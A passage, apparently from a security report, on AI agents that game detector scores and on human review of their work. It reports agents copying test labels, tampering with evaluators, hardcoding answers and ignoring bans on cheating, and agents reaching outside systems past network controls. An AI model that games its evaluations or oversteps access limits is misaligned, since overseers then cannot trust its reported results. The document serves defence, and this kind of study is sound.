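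Chen and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit more by ranking the models on their hidden-set results for each task and comparing each model's average rank with its exploitation rate. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Much of this correlation probably comes from four models, three Llamas and DeepSeek R1, which did poorly on the tasks and rarely exploited anything. The link is less clear among the stronger models. GPT-5.4 had the highest exploitation rate, but its hidden-set rank was slightly below the average for GPT models. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because a run stopped once the visible score was perfect, so an agent that copied the labels early had no more rounds to improve its model. The correlation is a reason to doubt that greater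 capability alone will fix the problem, but it isn't enough to predict how the next model will behave.

GPT and Claude models also took different shortcuts. GPT models copied the labels into the predictions in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds. Claude models more often added the evaluation records to the training data, doing so in 70.8% of their exploitative rounds. A third of Claude's exploitative runs never reached a perfect score. Those runs are harder to catch because a score of 97% looks like progress and raises less suspicion than a perfect one.

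### Deciding which runs exploited the score

GPT-5 mini judged the code from every round, and GPT-5.4 re-examined the rounds it flagged. A run counted as exploitative if GPT-5.4 confirmed at least one of those rounds.

To check GPT-5.4's verdicts, four people labelled a random sample of 216 rounds. GPT-5.4 matched their majority verdict in 197 of 214 cases (92.1%). It missed 15 exploitative rounds and wrongly flagged 2 others, so the total of 403 runs is more likely too low than too high.

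In a run with 30 rounds, the judge has 30 chances to raise a false alarm, so even rare mistakes could have inflated the count. That is unlikely, because the judges flagged none of the 102 runs by Llama 3.3 70B, which may have contained as many as 3,060 rounds. GPT-5.4 also judged its own runs and may have been lenient, but the true rate can't be much higher than the measured 97%.

These rates are for models from early 2026 or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models in the study with newer ones.

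### Pressure and prohibitions

To measure the effect of the user's tone, Chen and colleagues ran four agents once each on three tasks, which gives 12 runs for each tone:

| Tone | Example | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Hidden-set rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | "Beat the current best." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
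| Demanding (the default) | "I need a clear score jump next round!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

The difference between polite and demanding messages is probably real, but with so few runs the smaller differences could be chance. Runs with polite messages also had the best hidden results, so demanding messages improved only the visible score.

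Calm feedback isn't much of a safeguard, however. The feedback in the census test was fairly neutral, and all ten runs still exploited the labels. A revision loop that keeps returning "below target" may put the same pressure on an agent, even without a user.

The same 12-run design tested two additions to the prompt. Under the default prompt, every run exploited the labels. A reminder to treat them as a held-out test split reduced this to 9 of 12 runs. An explicit ban on using them for training, tuning, calibration or prediction reduced it to 1 of 12. The ban clearly helped, but that result is compatible with a true exploitation rate from under 1% to 38%.

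Two runs suggest why the wording mattered. In a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 reread the softer reminder and decided not to train on the labels. It then copied them into its answers and scored an F1 of 1.00 on the visible set and 0.01 on the hidden one. In a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered the same shortcut under the explicit ban, but decided against it after rereading the instruction. It scored 0.97 on both sets.

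Prohibitions have worked less well elsewhere. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on coding problems that can't be solved honestly, an instruction not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

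The effect is probably weaker because an agent with an impossible task has no honest way to complete it. An unreachable target could weaken a ban in the same way. A ban like the one in Argos's prompt is easy to add and worth including, but a team still needs a defence that works when the agent ignores the ban.

### Locking the evaluator, the test data or both

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested software-enforced defences. An agent works in a folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and can edit any of the files. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

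The benchmark separates two kinds of exploitation. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In test-data leakage, the training process reads held-out data or labels. Four access regimes leave one, both or neither of these possible. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that always tried both:

| Regime | Who computes the score | Test data during training | Did tampering work? | Did leakage work? |
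|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The script in the agent's folder | Readable | Always | Always |
| Locked evaluator | A clean copy outside the folder | Readable | Never | Always |
| Blocked test data | The script in the agent's folder | Blocked | Always | Never |
| Both defences | A clean copy outside the folder | Blocked | Never | Never |

Each defence alone left the other attack route fully open, but the two together stopped every attack in 120 episodes with each of two language models. The attacks were fixed scripts, so repeating them adds little evidence. The result confirms that the defences stop the attacks they were built for, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they would stop an agent that devises new ones. Atinafu and Cohen point out that their file monitoring runs inside the main process and can miss reads by other programs that a script starts. Keeping the test labels off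 the agent's machine would be simpler and safer.

Locking the evaluator raised the median runtime of ordinary agents by 25% to 31%, partly because the system computes a trusted score in addition to the agent's own. Blocking the test data alone added only a few percent. Both defences together added about 2% for a control that made no edits. Even the largest of these increases would add little time to a detection script that trains in minutes.

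Among the controls, the reported score also differed from the trusted one in 11 of 240 open episodes, although nobody had tampered with anything. Atinafu and Cohen label such cases inconclusive, and a security team should do the same rather than accuse an agent of tampering because of a mismatch alone.

### Where the 50% tampering rate comes from

Atinafu and Cohen then ran ordinary agents, prompting them only to improve the score. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half the episodes but never read the test data during training. Their tampering succeeded whenever the evaluator was open and never when it was locked.

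The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen1.5 (7 billion), both far less capable than the models a security team would use now. The rate also pools equal numbers of episodes from two types of agent. If one type edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, the pooled rate would be 50%.

This explanation fits the numbers well. The rate was 0.5 with both language models, in groups of 240 episodes. If each episode were more like a coin toss, some groups would probably have come out at 0.46 or 0.53. Atinafu and Cohen don't report the two types separately, so the explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the result mostly describes one agent design on three tasks.

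The definition is also broad, because any edit to the evaluation script counts as an attempt. A small model that rewrites every file it can access would qualify without planning to cheat. But scores rose well above their true values when the evaluator was open to edits, which means many of the edits were harmful.

The agents in AgentPressureBench mostly used labels, whereas those in *RewardHackingAgents* edited the evaluator, perhaps partly because that was more convenient in each case. Chen and colleagues' software requested the predictions and computed the score, which left the labels as the obvious shortcut, while Atinafu and Cohen gave the agent direct access to the evaluation script. When the evaluator was locked, the ordinary agents in *RewardHackingAgents* didn't switch to the test data, but a stronger model might respond to one closed route by trying another.

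### Memorising the answers from error reports

An agent can exploit a score without changing the evaluator or opening an answer file. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) describe finding this in July in a loop they had built for a real product. The agent had to write a program that takes a computer transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses, splits the text between them, and rejects recordings of anything else.

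The agent could read the scoring code but could edit only its own program. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each did three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The score measures error, so lower is better.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: experiments per run | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| First study: average error on the visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
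| First study: hardcoded verse numbers in each final program | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| Second study: average error on hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: the same, leaving out the rejection of other recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Both agents arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude stopped when progress slowed and refused to add special cases for single recordings, while Codex kept going and wrote many of them. One of its programs mapped one garbled transcript directly to the right verse. The scoring report had printed the expected verses after every mistake, so Codex could collect the answers from ordinary feedback, which the instructions did not prohibit.

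For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They hid 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the expected answers from the error reports, told the agents about the hidden test, and isolated each run from the others. Codex no longer hardcoded verse numbers. Nobody can tell which change was responsible, though memorising answers is harder when the error reports omit them and doesn't help on hidden recordings.

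Codex's core algorithm did better than Claude's on the hidden recordings, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's programs to do badly on them. Codex lost on the full score because one of its three programs accepted a recording that wasn't Quranic. The test set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's error. A detector's score can similarly depend on how it classifies a few rare attacks.

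Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer", and warn that three runs on one task don't establish lasting traits. The agent that memorised answers also wrote the better algorithm once memorising no longer raised its score, so a team that saw an agent hardcode answers would do better to repair its loop before rejecting the model. The best program from the second study had a tenth of the error of the hand-built one it was meant to replace, and it now runs in the product.

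Isolating runs from one another also mattered. In one run, Codex read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. Claude twice saved advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and started each new one in a fresh copy of the project, with no history or test data.

### What newer models do when the tests are hidden

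*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest test of late-2026 models, though it doesn't replicate the earlier experiments. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each made eight attempts at 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. The agents had some test cases to work with, and a separate program with no network connection then scored the finished work on hidden cases.

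Language models reviewed all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each finding. The agents tried to exploit the score in only 38 attempts (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, mostly because it wrote shortcuts for public test programs. Those shortcuts failed the hidden checks. Argon and the two weakest models, Inkling and Beam 1.0, accounted for 30 of the 38 cases. The other eleven models, including the strongest, accounted for eight, so these results don't show the link between capability and exploitation found in AgentPressureBench.

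Better models alone do not explain the fall from 30% to 1.3%. OWE-Bench has no impatient user and no target score, and the agent cannot access the labels that matter. Cole and colleagues also count an attempt only if the agent's commands show a clear purpose, and they list 11 borderline cases separately. The low rate is still encouraging for anyone who can hide the tests from the agent.

The agents rarely cheated, but their visible scores were still unreliable. Their work scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Most of this gap must come from honest overfitting and from conditions the agents failed to anticipate. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

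*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with exploitation in 314 of 456 recorded runs. That share depends on the agents and benchmarks in the collection, so it isn't an estimate for agents in general. A more informative finding is that the agents did legitimate work before they turned to a shortcut, so neither a scan of the workspace at the start nor a check of the final answer would have caught them.

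### Keeping the answers away from the script

A locked evaluator still has to run the detection script, and code that runs alongside the evaluator may be able to interfere with it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already computed. The paper's system, SplitBench, runs the agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers in a separate, trusted one. The trusted environment sends inputs to the code, receives its outputs and decides the score. Even a script that takes over its whole environment can't find the answers there or set its own score.

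Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design. The new scores agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. They then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. None of the others used a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most got through because the original tests were weak, so separation protects the answers but doesn't stop a weak test from accepting bad work.

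Detection suits this design better than most programming does. The evaluator can send flows without labels, collect the predictions and compare them with the true labels elsewhere. It should also treat the returned files as untrusted. *BenchShield* notes cases in which an evaluator opened an agent's file in a format that let code inside it run, and some common formats for saved classifiers have this weakness.

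Letting an agent write its own test removes the separation between the agent and the test that scores it. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), agents built business software, such as an invoice checker, and wrote tests to guide their improvements. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent reached a nearly perfect score on its own test, and in 26 it did so on the first attempt. The tests had a median of 7.5 examples. When Claude Opus 4.8 had room to improve on its own test, its score there rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the hidden score rose by 3.2. This can happen without cheating, because an easy test also inflates an honest agent's score.

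### What carries over to security data

None of these experiments measured how well an agent detects attacks. The closest security case is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which Houlamy and colleagues recount. Agents in internal cybersecurity tests got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. Those agents were practising attacks, so the incident is only weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat while writing a detector. But it shows that an agent with security skills may get to answers that a designer thought were inaccessible.

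The basic mechanism should carry over to security data, because a script can copy the "malicious" column in a table of network flows as easily as the income column in a table of census records. The defences should carry over too, since locking a file works regardless of what the file contains.

The rates at which agents raise the score without improving the model should not carry over to other settings. They vary from 0% to 97% between models on the same tasks, and they depend on the user's tone, the target and the wording of the prompt. A team could measure its own rate by putting a labelled file in a test workspace, running its usual agent a few dozen times and comparing the visible scores with hidden ones.

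Exploitation is harder to recognise in security data partly because memorising is sometimes legitimate. A rule that lists the addresses of known malicious servers is normal practice, whereas nobody has a good reason to hardcode the income of one person in a census. Askarbekuly and colleagues could count six-digit verse numbers, but counting hardcoded values in the same way would flag many useful detection rules. A judge reading the code would also have trouble, because an address that appears only in attacks may be a real indicator or an accident of the recording.

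When attacks are rare, an agent can also raise the score substantially by cheating on only a few of them. Suppose a validation set has 100 attacks among a million flows, and the detector catches 70. By hardcoding ten of the missed attacks, an agent raises the detector's recall to 80%, a believable improvement that takes ten lines of code. On a hidden set with another 100 attacks, chance alone could put the recall anywhere from about 61% to 79%. The visible and hidden scores could therefore differ by as little as one point, and the team might never notice the cheating. A larger hidden set would help, as would checking whether the attacks that an edit newly catches share anything besides being in the validation set.

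Labels in a SOC often come from how analysts closed earlier alerts, so they may be less secure than labels in a benchmark. An agent that can close alerts could change the labels later used to score its detectors, even if it never sees the evaluator or the test file. Locking the evaluator would not prevent this, so the agent that revises detectors should not have permission to close alerts that are used to build the test data.

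## Human review: what experiments and deployments show

Software can lock an evaluator or hide the labels, but most defensive systems also rely on a person to approve at least some of the agent's work. This review improves security only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. A reviewer who accepts every verdict just slows the process. Microsoft has measured how much reviewers contribute when working with an agent it sells.

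### The phishing triage trial

Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent labels each one as malicious or not and explains its verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, where Bono works. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

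- The Control group (52 analysts) got its emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The Aware group (56) got the emails that the agent had called malicious first, and saw each verdict with a short explanation.
- The Blind group (59) got its emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue. One malicious email was labeled "not malicious", with a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email, and one harmless email was labeled "malicious". Bono told the Aware group, accurately, that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were right. Pay for a serious attempt ranged from $35 to $85, depending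 on speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

The main outcome was the number of malicious emails analysts correctly identified per minute. In the product, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, so nobody reads them. But the Aware analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had read only the ones the agent flagged.

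| Measure | Unaided analysts | With a perfect agent | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute | Baseline | 6.5 times as many | 5.0 times as many |
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The last column is a better guide than the 6.5-fold gain highlighted in the paper's abstract, because Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples put the agent close to 80%. The gain drops further, to 3.1 times, if a fifth rather than an eighth of the reported emails are malicious. About four fifths of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent called harmless, and the rest comes from its verdicts and explanations.

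The gain in speed doesn't account for the attacks that the agent discards. An agent that flagged half as many attacks could produce the same gain if its flags were as precise and its emails took as long to read. Recall does count the missed attacks, and it falls from 0.79 to 0.70 with the imperfect agent. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a loss of four points, which isn't statistically significant, and concludes that the agent doesn't reduce protection. But groups of about fifty people are too small to rule out a loss that matters, and the trial was designed to test whether recall would stay within about three points of its level without the agent.

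### When the agent calls an attack harmless

The Aware group's answers on the full queue show how the verdicts influenced people:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | Aware | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
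| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. Each analyst had only one such email, so the comparison is between about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. Bono says that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and the data support this. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group did. But they agreed with the harmless verdicts much more often, whether the agent was right or wrong.

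Some of this agreement was reasonable. Under the scoring rule, answering "malicious" gives the better expected score only when the chance of an attack is above 20%, and the analysts knew that only about 5% of the cleared emails were malicious. The order may also have affected their answers, since the cleared emails came after all the flagged ones. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report it.

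Bono argues that people gain little by reading the emails the agent has cleared. The trial's figures allow a rough check. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It clears 880 emails, including 24 attacks. Analysts who read all 880 would catch about 13 of those attacks, raising overall recall from 70% to 81%, but they would also mark about 120 harmless emails as malicious. The reading would take about 26 hours at 1.8 minutes per email. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the total time per queue only if they are minutes.) Most teams could probably use those hours better, for example by reading a random sample of the cleared emails to measure what the agent misses.

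They could also demand more evidence before the agent clears anything. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested agents that investigate security alerts in public datasets and found that the agents missed attacks mostly when they had gathered incomplete evidence. Having the model review its work in the same context sometimes added errors. A redesign that included a separate judge with stricter requirements for closing an alert cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%.

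### Automation bias and what reduces it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. In the phishing trial, agreeing took one click, while finding a reason to disagree meant opening a folder and going through screenshots, links and attachments.

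Explaining an AI's verdict doesn't reliably improve human review. According to research that Liu and Gao review, explanations can make people rely on an AI more, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. People rely on the AI less if they must record their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

Another option is to show the evidence and withhold the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people checking facts with an AI assistant, using cases where the assistant was unsure. When the assistant's judgement was right, people who saw only the evidence it had found were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without it. Even when the judgement was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. Displays that showed more of the assistant's judgement led to over-reliance. The phishing trial could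 have tested whether withholding the verdict works for security analysts by adding a group that saw only the agent's evidence.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC workers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). These workers usually complain about false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about attacks that are missed because nobody checked. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 professionals by the security training organisation SANS. Respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. The phishing trial suggests that they should be at least as careful about letting it rule an attack out.

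### Analysts with an agent in a working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university's SOC and studied how six analysts used it on 108 real tickets. The agent looked up the evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, and the analyst decided how to close the ticket. The analysts were clearly reading the drafts, since they reused text from 98 of them but kept the verdict in only 72 and deleted the recommended action in 34.

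Of the 36 verdicts the reviewers changed, 34 became milder, and the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The study therefore shows that people removed false alarms, but it provides little evidence of whether they would catch an attack that the agent had dismissed.

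The analysts were good at supplying local knowledge. The agent was unsure about 15 tickets in which a computer had used a service that makes it reachable from outside the network. Analysts closed them as harmless because university students often do this with their own devices. An agent could learn that fact from a note, but a SOC has many such facts and few are written down.

Analysts used the agent much more once they could check its evidence at a glance. In the first four weeks, when the agent reported its lookups as text, they used it on only three tickets. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original sources, and use rose soon afterwards. One analyst also caught an invented domain name by asking the agent for its source. But use was voluntary and the researchers who built the agent also worked in the SOC, so analysts elsewhere might behave differently.

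### Where people approve changes in a 5G core

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes agents that write and maintain detection rules for a large telecom operator's 5G core, the central part of the network that manages connections and routes traffic. The operator is apparently Orange, because an Orange security architect describes what seems to be the same system in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026).

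1. A conventional anomaly detector scores the incoming data and passes on only unusual samples.
2. A triage agent decides whether the pattern is new.
3. Another agent writes a detection rule with test data, while a third may propose a response, such as isolating a machine.
4. A reviewer agent submits each proposal to a policy written in ordinary code. The policy approves it, rejects it or escalates it to an analyst.

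New rules need an analyst's approval only when they are escalated. Escalated cases include proposals with low confidence and anything that affects especially sensitive equipment. Analysts also check some rules after release, and engineers review changes to the policy itself.

A sample policy in InfoQ lets a rule go live without human review if the rule could affect at most 0.5% of customer traffic, the agent's confidence is at least 0.7, the change is reversible, and the equipment is not on the sensitive list. The limits for isolating a machine are stricter, at most 0.2% of traffic and at least 0.9 confidence. Keeping these limits in code is sensible because a persuasive argument can't change them. But the agent that proposes the action also estimates its effect on traffic and its own confidence, so an overconfident agent could avoid human review. The article says proposals with too large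 an effect go to a person, but the printed code rejects them automatically.

The reported benefits are substantial:

- Average times to detect and to respond to incidents each fell by about 40%.
- The human work needed for a new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes, a twelvefold cut.
- The agents produced more than 80 rules that nobody would otherwise have written.

InfoQ acknowledges that these figures come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident metrics. The article doesn't give the number of incidents, the times before and after, or the period covered. It also leaves out the rules' precision and recall, how many rules people checked, and how many turned out to be wrong. An average time to detect normally covers only detected attacks, so it can improve while more attacks go unnoticed. A cut from three hours to 15 minutes could mean that the agent did most of the work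 well or that people checked the rules less thoroughly than they would their own.

It is also unclear how widely the system was used. InfoQ calls it a "current production pattern", but in June 2026 CNCF described it as in active development and being rolled out, and presented faster detection as a goal. The architecture is worth studying, but the figures are not documented well enough for another company to base a forecast on them.

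### Reviewing a changed detector

Each decision in the phishing trial affected one email, but a mistake in a changed detector affects every event it processes until someone notices. The reviewer also has to predict from the code how the detector will handle data nobody has seen yet.

Research on AI-written code gives some idea of how well people review agents' work, though none of the studies below used detection rules. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that coding agents proposed to popular public projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that no human reviewed is probably lower.

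Familiarity may make reviewers more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for changes by GitHub's Copilot agent rose by 9.1 percentage points over time, and those for another agent, Devin, by 3.8. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of all of them. These increases could reflect declining scrutiny, better code from the agents, or both.

Telling reviewers that a language model wrote the code isn't enough to make them review it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, people spent longer on code with that label but did not examine it more thoroughly.

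Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes broke it visibly, and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks. People easily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread evidence that did. A detector that has stopped catching one kind of attack has this type of defect, since it runs normally and produces fewer alerts, which gives people less reason to complain.

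A clearer account of what the agent did may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that works through a web browser. In one session, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study this small could have missed a moderate improvement, but the false confidence is a reason to be cautious about relying on a well-written summary.

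### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer of a changed detector should see at least what changed between the two versions, which alerts were gained and lost, and results on unseen data. None of these experiments tested that combination, but the results on evidence and visible failures support it.

Comparing versions of a script can reveal that the agent added an exclusion or hardcoded an address, but judging the effect of an edit takes skill. SESAA's XPath exclusions, for example, had sensible comments but still matched unsafe code. The agent's description of its changes is a poor substitute for the code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites research in which the most common mismatch between agents' descriptions and their code was that the description claimed a change the code didn't contain.

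Software finds the alerts gained and lost by running both versions on the same recorded data and listing every item on which they disagree. If an exclusion removes an alert about a known attack, the attack appears on the list, so the reviewer doesn't have to deduce the loss from the code.

A reviewer who reads only a small sample of a long list of dropped alerts can miss every real attack in it. Suppose a new version drops 600 alerts, of which 12 were real attacks. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 35% chance of seeing none of the 12. Reading 150 reduces that chance to about 3%. Grouping the alerts by the edit that removed them would help further, because one bad exclusion usually removes similar alerts.

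The agent may have used the recorded data while revising, so the reviewer also needs results on unseen data, with a separate figure for each kind of attack. In Google's search for a misuse classifier, the summary score did not reflect a large rise in missed jailbreaks.

It would also help if reviewers, before seeing the list, wrote down which alerts they expect to change. This applies the finding about deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and a surprise on the list would give them a specific question to investigate. Reviewers also need to know what the agent did besides editing the detector, such as whether it relabelled the test data, because they can't tell this from the script. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends reviewing agents' actions separately from their code, but found that only 20% of developers logged or audited those actions.

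### Speed and the consequences of an error

All this review takes time, and attacks can continue in the meantime. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and fix threats at machine speed. The argument has some merit for detection rules. If an agent and an engineer can produce a rule with 15 minutes of human work, a day in an approval queue becomes the slowest step, and the attack may be over before the rule is approved. Human review also has to be worth the time it takes, and in the phishing trial more than half of the emails that unaided analysts called malicious were harmless.

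In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) argues that fast verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes alerts. Vuksan's example is the 3CX breach, in which malicious code reached companies through official updates to a business phone program, so the software looked legitimate. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) would let an agent investigate independently within set limits, but would put tighter limits on its power to block systems, remove people's access or close investigations. Antipov also warns that missing logs can make an attack look like an absence of evidence, and that a better language model will not fix this.

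Whether an agent's action needs approval can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A new rule that only raises alerts can go live at once, with a limit on the number of alerts, because a mistake wastes some of the analysts' time and someone can switch the rule off. A rule that quarantines mail, as rules activated by Sublime's ADÉ can, needs stronger evidence because it may interrupt somebody's work. A person should usually approve isolating a server that handles payments, unless waiting would clearly be worse.

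Changes that reduce detection should get the slowest review. If an agent proposes an exclusion, waiting a day for approval means another day of false alarms, which is annoying but seldom dangerous, whereas a bad exclusion can hide attacks for years. Speed matters more for changes that add detection, and mistakes in those are easier to see. A flood of false alarms does need a quick response, but a temporary exclusion would handle it.

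The sample 5G policy doesn't make this distinction. It measures consequences by the share of customer traffic that an action could disrupt, and an exclusion that stops a rule from detecting an attack disrupts no traffic. Such a change could go live without human approval if the agent was confident and the equipment wasn't on the sensitive list. A policy for detectors also needs a limit on the alerts a change can remove.

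## Release controls, audit trails and the law

Even careful reviewers sometimes approve a bad change, so a security team also needs to limit the damage and find out afterwards what went wrong. One of the best-documented bad detection updates came from the security company CrowdStrike and involved no AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that made their Windows computers crash. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

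### How CrowdStrike's update got through

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new software and by sending out small data files with new matching criteria, which work much like detection rules. The faulty update was one of these data files.

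CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value. The first criteria that CrowdStrike released for the template, in March and April, had the same wildcard and worked.
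3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets of criteria. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. The validator, a program that checks new criteria before release, compared them with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the criteria passed.
5. Sensors tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

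The validator relied on the same wrong definition as the criteria it was checking, so rerunning it would not have exposed the fault. Loading the new file on one test computer very probably would have. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the criteria because the template had passed a stress test in March, earlier criteria had worked, and it trusted the validator. An agent's rule that has only passed a syntax check has likewise not been shown to work when loaded.

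CrowdStrike released new sensor software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped these stages. CrowdStrike released the bad file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but by then it had reached millions of machines. Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and the number of Windows sensors online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

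CrowdStrike has since started checking the number of fields, guarding against reads past the end of the list, testing every new set of criteria, and releasing each set in stages. Any one of these measures would probably have prevented the outage or made it much smaller.

### Cloudflare's oversized classifier file

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and uses a classifier to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The classifier depends on a file that lists its features, which software rebuilds every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file caused an outage on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the classifier normally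 used about 60 features, so doubling alone doesn't explain how it passed 200.)

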